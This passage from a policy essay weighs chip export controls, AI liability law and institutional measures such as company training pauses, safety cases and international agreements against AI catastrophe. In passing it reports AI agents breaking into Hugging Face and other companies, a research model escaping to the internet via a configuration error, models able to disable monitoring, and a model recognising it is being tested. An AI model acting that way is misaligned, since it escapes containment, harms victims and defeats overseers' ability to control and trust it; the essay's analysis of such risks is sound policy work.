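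Chip controls can both lower and raise structural risk. Fewer leading developers would make an agreement easier to negotiate and verify, and the Metaculus forecasters expected hardware policy to affect how many there are. But five American companies already own 71% of the world's AI computing power, and keeping chips from others helps to concentrate power further. Controls can also add to the rivalry that makes both countries reluctant to slow down.

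The largest gap in the chip controls concerns the risk of losing control of AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran inside OpenAI, and the Claude models that broke into real companies came from Anthropic. US export controls do not deny chips to either developer. If a leading American company builds the first system capable of escaping human control, delaying its Chinese competitors does not delay that system.

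Suppose that Chinese developers account for a tenth of a 6-point risk of loss of control, and that safety research removes 2% of the risk each month. If ending smuggling added 1.4 months to their lag, it would remove about 0.02 points under the formula for the value of delay. If the extra time for defenders also removed 0.01 points of misuse risk, the total would be 0.03 points, a tenth of the 0.30 points that the alignment programme removes in the earlier examples. Enforcement would be the better investment only if it cost less than a tenth as much as the programme.

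The benefit would be much larger if American companies used their longer lead to slow down. An extra 1.4 months of safety research before anyone built a dangerous system would reduce the risk by about 0.17 points. But each company also has to consider its American rivals, which are closer behind than the Chinese ones. On the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI and Google trail Anthropic by 3 points, while the best Chinese model trails by 18. A company that slows down because China is far behind could still be overtaken by an American rival, which the chip controls don't restrict.

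## What liability law has done so far

Liability law applies to the American developers that chip controls do not restrict. If every developer had to pay for the harm its systems cause, a careful company would be at less of a disadvantage against a careless rival, because the rival would expect to pay more. The effect depends on how much of the harm developers would have to pay for in practice.

### How paying for harm changes behaviour

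In the standard economic model, a company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × H

where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending and H is the harm the company would have to pay for. The table shows an invented product that could cause $100 million of harm.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
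| $1 million | 6% | $6 million | $7 million |
| $2 million | 4% | $4 million | $6 million |
| $3 million | 3.5% | $3.5 million | $6.5 million |

A company that pays for all the harm it causes spends $2 million on care and no more, because a third million would prevent only $500,000 of expected harm.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts define reasonable care as spending $2 million on precautions, both rules lead to the same precautions, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to release the product. If the product earns $5 million and its expected harm after those precautions is $4 million, a company under the negligence rule would release it and keep $3 million, leaving other people to bear the harm. Under strict liability, the company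 would also have to pay for the harm, bringing its total expected cost to $6 million, so it would keep the product off the market.

How well negligence works also depends on what courts count as reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that US courts look only at a narrow set of established precautions. A driver who hits someone is liable for speeding or texting, but not for deciding to make the trip. Similarly, a developer that ran all the usual safety tests would probably owe nothing if a user then bypassed its safeguards and ran a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, so that strict liability applies. In the table, if courts recognised only the first $1 million of precautions, a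 company under the negligence rule would spend no more than that on them.

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that supporters of strict liability often overlook how greatly it would increase duplicated insurance cover, and that the people it is meant to protect could lose more through higher insurance costs than they gain in safety. This objection is serious for ordinary accidents but weaker for catastrophes, which existing policies mostly do not cover.

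### Why the incentive weakens for catastrophes

A company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 billion but the expected payment is at most $5 billion. A precaution that costs $10 billion and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 billion but the company's expected payment by only $2.5 billion. A precaution that cut the harm from $10 trillion to $5 trillion would save the company nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it.

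The expected payment is probably even lower than $5 billion, because much of an AI company's value lies in software, staff and expected profits, which could disappear after a disaster. If only a tenth of the $500 billion were left when the victims won their case, the expected payment would be $500 million.

The worst catastrophes might leave no victims alive to bring a lawsuit and no court to hear it. In less extreme cases, the victims would still have to prove who caused the harm. Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes its methods, which helps competitors catch up and leads other companies to rush out unsafe products. The developer has raised the risk, but nobody could plausibly sue it for the harm that follows.

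Payment can also come too late to influence a company's decisions. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, and the US Supreme Court did not rule on the punitive damages until 2008. A start-up that could run out of money in two years has little reason to worry about damages it might have to pay 19 years from now.

A lack of assets may not be the main problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, which firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft could pay themselves. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Many industry leaders believe that whoever wins the race to AGI will decide humanity's fate, and a large bill may seem minor by comparison.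 If he is right, even a much larger expected payment would probably change their behaviour less than the model predicts. A lack of assets would still be a problem in the $10 trillion example, since no company could pay for harm on that scale.

### Charging for near misses

Weil's solution is to make companies pay for catastrophes they risked but did not cause. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The company would pay for their injuries, plus punitive damages for the wider danger of deploying a system that deceives people. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's award:

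S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm that would be too large for any court to collect damages for, judged from what the company should have known when it trained or deployed the system. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is the total ordinary damages expected from the system. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's type of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries.

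Weil imagines a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the value US agencies use, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, and N, a millionth of that, would be $80 billion. A plaintiff who suffered a typical type of injury and a tenth of the total ordinary damages would receive $8 billion.

A company might respond by preventing only the small harms that lead to lawsuits, leaving the risk of catastrophe unchanged. Weil acknowledges this danger, and the last ratio in his formula, EP, is meant to reduce it. If halving a type of injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If it would cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2 and the award is much smaller. A company would therefore save little by preventing injuries unrelated to catastrophe.

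The proposal also requires near misses to be much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount a company and its insurers can pay if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that amount if there are ten. The $500 billion company would need 20 near misses for each $10 trillion catastrophe, and 160,000 for each extinction. A hostile system that behaved well until it was sure of winning might produce no near misses.

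US law is a further obstacle. According to Weil's *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that did not occur. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2003 that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages. In the *Exxon Valdez* case, it cut an award originally set at $5 billion to about $500 million, roughly equal to the ordinary damages. An $8 billion award for a $1 million injury would be 8,000 times the ordinary damages. Congress could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit.

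Juries would also have to estimate N. Weil replied, in a piece published by the Institute for Law & AI, that any programme to reduce AI risk, including regulation or philanthropy, depends on such an estimate. That is true, but a jury's mistake could bankrupt a company, so a court has reason to demand better evidence than a donor does.

### Making developers buy insurance

Weil also wants the law to require developers to carry liability insurance. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares this with proposals for private auditors to certify developers. A developer would choose and pay its auditor, so the auditor would have a reason to be lenient. An insurer, by contrast, would lose its own money if it underestimated the danger. Insurers could also charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, and reassess a developer before a large new training run.

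Insurers' funds are also limited, and no group of private insurers could cover the estimated $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States. Weil therefore expects premiums to reflect only moderate harms, but he thinks they would still help with larger ones because the precautions are similar. For example, better containment would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and would also make a much worse escape less likely.

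Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes raising the limit by making all frontier developers share liability for damage that one of them cannot pay for. If five companies worth $500 billion each shared the cost in the earlier example, the expected payment would rise from $5 billion to $25 billion, still only a quarter of the expected harm. The companies would also have a reason to monitor one another.

A government could instead charge for the risk in advance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes compulsory government cover, with fees based on experts' estimates of the danger. The fees would act as a tax on risk, so they would work even if a catastrophe left nobody alive to make a claim. But they would depend on the experts' estimates, which vary enormously.

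Insurance can also make people less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout's 2025 article describes insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. He favours requiring only a few large companies to insure against catastrophes, through one specialised insurer ideally owned by the developers. Trout works for an AI insurance company but says it did not fund the research.

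Without a legal requirement, more insurers are adding exclusions for AI to their policies. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article, explains that large insurers lack data and worry that one fault could affect many customers at once, while specialists accept the risk on narrow terms. An exclusion gives a wealthy company more reason to be careful, because it has to pay for accidents itself, but the victims of a small company may get nothing.

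### Evidence from other industries

Doctors, drivers, oil companies and nuclear operators have faced liability for decades, and the results are mixed.

In medicine, most victims of negligence never sue. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) reviewed about 30,000 records from New York hospitals and identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, only eight of whom had filed a claim. When so few victims sue, a hospital's expected payment is far below the harm it causes.

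The threat of a lawsuit can also lead to spending that doesn't make anyone safer. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied US military hospitals, where active-duty personnel could not sue over their treatment but their families could. Spending on hospital care was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, and their outcomes were not measurably worse. AI developers might similarly pay for tests and paperwork that look good in court without making their systems safer.

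Studies of drivers provide some evidence that liability prevents harm. No-fault laws limit lawsuits after a crash and require each driver's own insurer to pay. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) compared US states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that these laws increased deaths by about 6%. It also found that more insurance led to more deaths. Other studies have found that no-fault laws had no effect on deaths.

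Large oil tanker spills have become much rarer, but it is unclear how much liability law contributed. Worldwide, they fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about nine in the 1980s and about two in the 2010s, according to the industry body ITOPF. Most of that decline came before the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which increased shipowners' liability after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The Act also required new tankers to have double hulls, which may explain some of the later decline.

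Companies can also avoid liability by moving dangerous work into small firms with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, compared industries by how much they exposed workers to hazards and estimated that this practice increased the number of small US companies by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A large AI developer might leave its riskiest products to a start-up.

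Nuclear power is the closest precedent for applying liability law to catastrophic risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance but capped their liability. The cap is now roughly $16 billion per accident, and every reactor's owner contributes after a serious accident. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, considers this a successful model for AI. Weil objects that a cap helps compensate victims but weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents.

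The nuclear industry's history suggests that liability insurance alone was not enough. Operators already had it when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. Afterwards they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and an insurer they jointly owned later used the institute's inspections in setting premiums. Trout credits this system with raising safety standards across the industry, but regulators' power to revoke licences supported it. The operators cooperated because an accident at one plant could ruin all of them, and AI developers may face the same risk.

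The evidence from motoring is most relevant to frequent, traceable harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. None of these studies measures whether liability prevents an event that would bankrupt the company responsible.

### Laws and proposals

The European Union has abandoned its main attempt to write liability rules specifically for AI. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. The directive would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. A separate product liability directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, but victims still have to show that the product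 was defective.

US politicians have proposed changes in both directions. The CLAIM Act, a House proposal, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). After the summer's break-ins, senators from both parties also called for civil and criminal liability (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

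In Illinois, a bill introduced in February 2026 would protect frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The protection would apply even if AI had helped someone make a biological weapon. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* notes that developers would lose it if they had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Such a law would remove the incentive that liability gives developers to prevent the largest harms, whether from misuse or loss of control.

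### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the company misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

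The suit resembles Weil's near-miss cases because the state is concerned about future harm as well as the damage to Hugging Face, but its remedies are different. Giving up profits would remove what OpenAI gained from taking the risk, which could be far less than the expected harm to others. An order to change OpenAI's practices would work more like regulation and could reduce risk even if the company never paid for a catastrophe.

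Near misses may also be fairly common. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta described the break-in as one of "80 known incidents". If all 80 counted as near misses, they would satisfy Weil's condition for the $10 trillion catastrophe, provided that such a catastrophe is no more likely than one for every 20 incidents, though nobody knows the true ratio.

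OpenAI says that every major AI company faces the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident. Those changes came before the suit, so they don't show that the suit made OpenAI safer. Fear of a lawsuit may have contributed, but so may embarrassment and attention from customers and politicians.

### Character.AI runs short of money

A defendant with few assets may go bankrupt after being sued, as Character.AI did. In 2024 a Florida mother sued the company, whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too. The company settled five cases in 2026 and filed for bankruptcy that October. It had once reported a valuation of $1 billion, but CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) puts its assets at $50 million to $100 million.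 Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million.

Lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Anyone who wins a further claim may have to share the company's remaining assets with its other creditors.

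Lawsuits may have made Character.AI's chatbots safer. After families sued, the company added links to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with the chatbots. Politicians were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause. The changes came after children had died, and a company can't learn from an AI catastrophe in the same way.

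### Whether liability would pay for alignment research

Weil expects strict liability and punitive damages to make developers invest more in alignment and release powerful systems more slowly. But a company that wants to reduce its expected liability will choose the cheapest precaution, which may be better isolation, tighter access or a delayed release. These measures can all reduce risk without helping anyone align a more powerful system.

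Alignment research also benefits competitors, which weakens each company's reason to pay for it. A $1 billion project that cut four developers' expected liability payments by $400 million each would save them $1.6 billion in total, yet no single developer would fund it. Weil acknowledges that liability leaves this gap and suggests prizes, subsidies and philanthropy to fill it. An insurer owned by all four developers could also fund the project, which is one reason Trout favours that arrangement.

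Liability might discourage some useful research. California's complaint cites OpenAI's reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. If publishing such findings gives plaintiffs evidence, companies may investigate less or keep the results private. The experts in RAND's Delphi study rated incentives to disclose risks above liability, so a law that increased liability but reduced disclosure could do more harm than good.

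Strict liability could make existing alignment research more valuable. A company can use better training methods to release a dangerous system earlier, but it has less reason to do so if it has to pay for the harm the system still causes.

A donor could therefore compare funding a campaign for a liability law with funding alignment research. Suppose a $5 million campaign raises the chance of a strict liability law by 10 percentage points, and the law would make developers spend an extra $40 million a year on alignment. The expected increase in spending is $4 million a year, or $20 million over five years, which is four times what the donor could have given to researchers. If only a quarter of the companies' money goes to research as useful as the donor would have chosen, the two options fund the same amount of useful alignment work. The campaign would then reduce risk more than the donation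 only if the law's effects on isolation, access and release dates reduced risk by more than its effects on disclosure increased it.

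## What changes to institutions have done so far

Institutional redesign changes who decides whether to train or release a system, and under which rules, whereas liability law leaves the decision with the developer and makes bad decisions more expensive. Companies and governments tried institutional redesign in 2026, mostly after the Hugging Face break-in, and researchers drafted international agreements that would go much further. Most of the changes are only months old, so what organisations did is clearer than whether it reduced the danger.

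### Company frameworks and pauses

In a safety framework, a company promises that if tests show a model has a dangerous ability, it will add protections or stop until it has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features that the frameworks share. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI itself writes the rules, runs the tests and judges the results. A group of its leaders recommends the safeguards, top management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

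The Critical rule first applied in the summer of 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be Critical for hacking as reasons for concern. Two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. By 11 September OpenAI had released the model with stronger safeguards. The framework seems to have had some effect, but the break-in would probably have led to changes even without it.

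OpenAI stopped again in late September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks. The head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

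OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October under new rules. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI, says that training now has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures address the open connection that made several of the summer's break-ins possible, so they probably reduced the chance of another. But three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

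A company may also lose less from a pause than it seems to. In early September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because heavy use of Astra had left it short of computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company in that position can use the chips freed by a pause to serve customers.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, but on 30 November it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The Next Web says critics cited the February decision in November when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), and the company had raised $81 billion on the stock market less than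 two weeks earlier. Anthropic may wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Anthropic paused nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause. At least in this case, written commitments look like a poor guide to what a company will do. The managers who chose this pause can decide against another, and they will be under the most pressure to do so when a rival is about to overtake them.

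### What a six-week delay achieves

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, has estimated how much time such measures add. Its model simulates a loop in which computing power and research produce better AI, which then speeds up the research. Users can change one part of the loop to see how much later certain milestones arrive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

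The effect is small because research continues during the delay. A simplified calculation gives the same result. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, working without it for 42 days loses 6% of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law barring companies from using a much more capable model to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. The table applies the formula for the value of delay to Lifland's medians. It uses the earlier invented figures of a 6-point risk of loss of control and safety research that removes 2% of the remaining risk each month.

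| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work | Risk removed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Not estimated separately | 0.01 |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.24 to 0.58 |

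A complete six-week stop to capabilities research would remove about 0.17 points, many times more than Anthropic's chosen delay. All these figures are for a delay that holds back every leading developer equally. Anthropic's closest rivals have made no such commitment, so its own delay may remove even less than 0.01 points by this route. But the formula doesn't account for any increase in safety work. If Anthropic moves many of its researchers to alignment and security for six weeks, their work could easily matter more than the two or three days of delay.

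### Safety cases and outside assessors

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, as in aviation and nuclear power. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied.

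*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies the method to two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while hiding different aims. Deceptive alignment is much harder to argue about. Testers can measure a model's knowledge of pathogens, but good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested, as Fable 5.2 seems to.

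In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which he compares to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The vulnerabilities METR and Redwood Research found in October suggest that outsiders with good access do find problems. But these programmes are voluntary, and an assessor who depends on the company for access has a reason to be lenient, much like Weil's auditors.

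### What governments have changed

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would make a pause possible, but the letter did not ask for an immediate one.

Some of what the letter called for then happened. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown, and President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers. The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and a White House accord encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators. The letter may have helped, but the Hugging Face break-in happened in the same month and would have encouraged the same measures. Trump ruled out a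 general slowdown, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Binding rules have moved more slowly. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary review. The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Laws already in force have had some influence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice. Because it largely applies parts of the existing *Preparedness Framework*, it is better evidence that the law changed what OpenAI publishes than that it changed how OpenAI trains models.

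None of these measures lets a government stop a training run because it is too dangerous. Amodei wants Congress to create that power, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports pacing through joint action by companies and government measures, without yet giving details. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is more specific, with four options:

- A temporary ban on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.
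- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
- A rule that only AI trained at least nine months earlier may help with AI research.
- A limit on the risk each company may run, which independent assessors would estimate.

Under the second option, companies would have to publish almost everything they did with the safety share, because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. This would discourage companies from using the share to make their models more capable, since they would pay the whole cost and give the results to their competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

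For the fourth option, the AI Futures Project gives an example in which going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover and regulation lowers it to about 40%. It says this means allowing each of three leading companies to run a risk of roughly 1% a month. Over 18 months, the three companies' combined risk at that limit would be 42%. But if the slowdown worked and stretched those 18 months to 30, the total would reach 60%. Keeping it at 40% would require lowering the monthly limit to about 0.6%. A monthly limit on risk therefore needs a limit on the total as well.

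### Rules triggered by forecasts

Most if-then rules wait until a model has shown a dangerous ability, and by then it may be too late. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) suggests acting on predictions instead. A public agency would run several AI models as forecasters, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier company. Each forecaster would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one to 12 months if the company carried on as planned. If the probability passed a threshold, the company would have to stop developing more advanced models. It could resume once the forecast risk of doing so had fallen and stayed down.

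Each forecast would be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. One example is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, if OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 by June 2028 without better biosecurity safeguards. Abaluck also requires that access to the model be a substantial cause of the deaths.

The proposal has one advantage over voluntary pauses, which is that it states in advance when a pause ends. But it depends on forecasts that nobody can check directly. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. The chance of seeing no disaster in three years is 97% if the first is right and 99.7% if the second is, so three years without a disaster would barely help show which is right. Abaluck would test the forecasters on more common events, such as test scores and minor security incidents, but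 skill at predicting those might not carry over to pandemics.

In June, Abaluck found that the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public who makes forecasts, but less accurate than superforecasters. That gap has since nearly closed. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published by Metaculus in December, reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. Accuracy may therefore be a smaller obstacle than honesty, since a company might hide information from the forecasters, or a misaligned model might hide its own code. Abaluck proposes heavily penalizing companies that hide information and using several forecasting models of different origins, but accepts that nobody can entirely prevent a model from hiding things.

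There is also still no threshold. Abaluck says only that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would demand immediate action, and leaves lower levels of risk for further study. People who disagree about how much risk to accept would argue instead about where to set the threshold.

### Two plans for an international deal

A slowdown in one country can last only as long as that country's lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research. In its main scenario, Plan A, the United States and China make a deal before either has passed serious domestic rules. All AI research becomes public, which makes secret progress harder and gives companies less reason to race. Engineers modify data centres so that the centres can run existing models but cannot train new ones.

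During a long pause, chips pile up while nobody uses them to advance AI. If the deal then collapsed, both countries could use the whole stock at once, and AI might advance faster than if they had never paused. *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement meant to keep either side from gaining an advantage by racing ahead with its stored chips after a collapse.

MIRI's technical governance team published a stricter draft in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what experts think GPT-4 needed in 2023, and monitor those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time,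 a hidden cluster just below that size would pass the monitoring threshold in under three weeks but take about five years to reach the ban threshold.

Better algorithms would weaken this limit, as they weaken chip controls, so the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. The proposal would enforce the agreement with sanctions at first, then with sabotage or military force against a country that kept building.

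Lifland names both plans as deals the United States should try to negotiate. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small while development continues. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

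### An agreement that worked and one that failed

Two older agreements show what such plans need. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and countries have since phased out about 99% of them. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Cheating could also be detected by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced about half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

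The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

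| Agreement | What it limits | How others would detect cheating | What a cheat stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Training and secret research | Public research, modified data centres | Its stock of chips |
| MIRI's draft | Training above 10²⁴ operations, dangerous research | Chip tracking, inspections | Trade, then its data centres |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Air measurements, trade records | Trade in the chemicals, access to funds |
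| Biological Weapons Convention | All biological weapons | No inspections | Little in practice |

The comparison can't isolate the effect of verification, because the ozone chemicals were an ordinary product with substitutes and the pathogens were military secrets. It does suggest that an AI agreement would hold up better for large data centres than for research on algorithms. Large data centres resemble the ozone case because few companies can make the chips and the buildings use a great deal of power. Location checks on chips would make them even easier to detect. Research on algorithms is closer to the biological case, since a small team can do it in an ordinary building. Both plans still need to control that research, and a secret discovery becomes more valuable the longer an agreement lasts.

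AI also has no harmless substitute. Countries could keep using existing models under either plan, but they would give up much of the economic and military advantage they want from better ones.

### A large effect and a small chance

Better institutions are the only measure that could reduce risk on all three routes. A government that can hold back a dangerous model can do so whether the danger is what users might do with it, what it might do by itself, or how it would change the balance of power.

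In the AI Futures Project's illustration, the risk falls from 75% to 40%, a reduction of about 47%. The same reduction would take 2.8 points off a 6-point risk of loss of control. If the rules also cut 2 points of misuse risk and 1 point of structural risk by a quarter (an invented figure), the total reduction would be about 3.6 points, 12 times the 0.30 points from the alignment programme. To be as cost-effective as the programme, a campaign for such rules would have to raise the chance of their adoption by about 8.5 percentage points if it cost the same, or 0.85 points if it cost a tenth as much.

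This comparison doesn't depend much on the size of the risk of loss of control, because the rules and the alignment programme each remove a share of that risk. A pessimist and an optimist could both use the comparison if they agreed on the 47%, which is an illustration, not a measurement, and on how far a campaign can shift the odds.

That second number is hard to estimate and changes quickly. Company leaders now support rules that the RAND panel considered unlikely in early 2025, but the president opposes a slowdown and Congress has passed none of the proposals. A donor could depend less on politics by funding preparation. The AI Futures Project recommends testing a 5% to 20% minimum for safety research, vetting auditors in advance and developing ways to verify how companies use their chips. This work is useful under several of the proposed laws, and it would let a government act quickly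 after a serious incident.

### Rivals, abuse and the wrong rule

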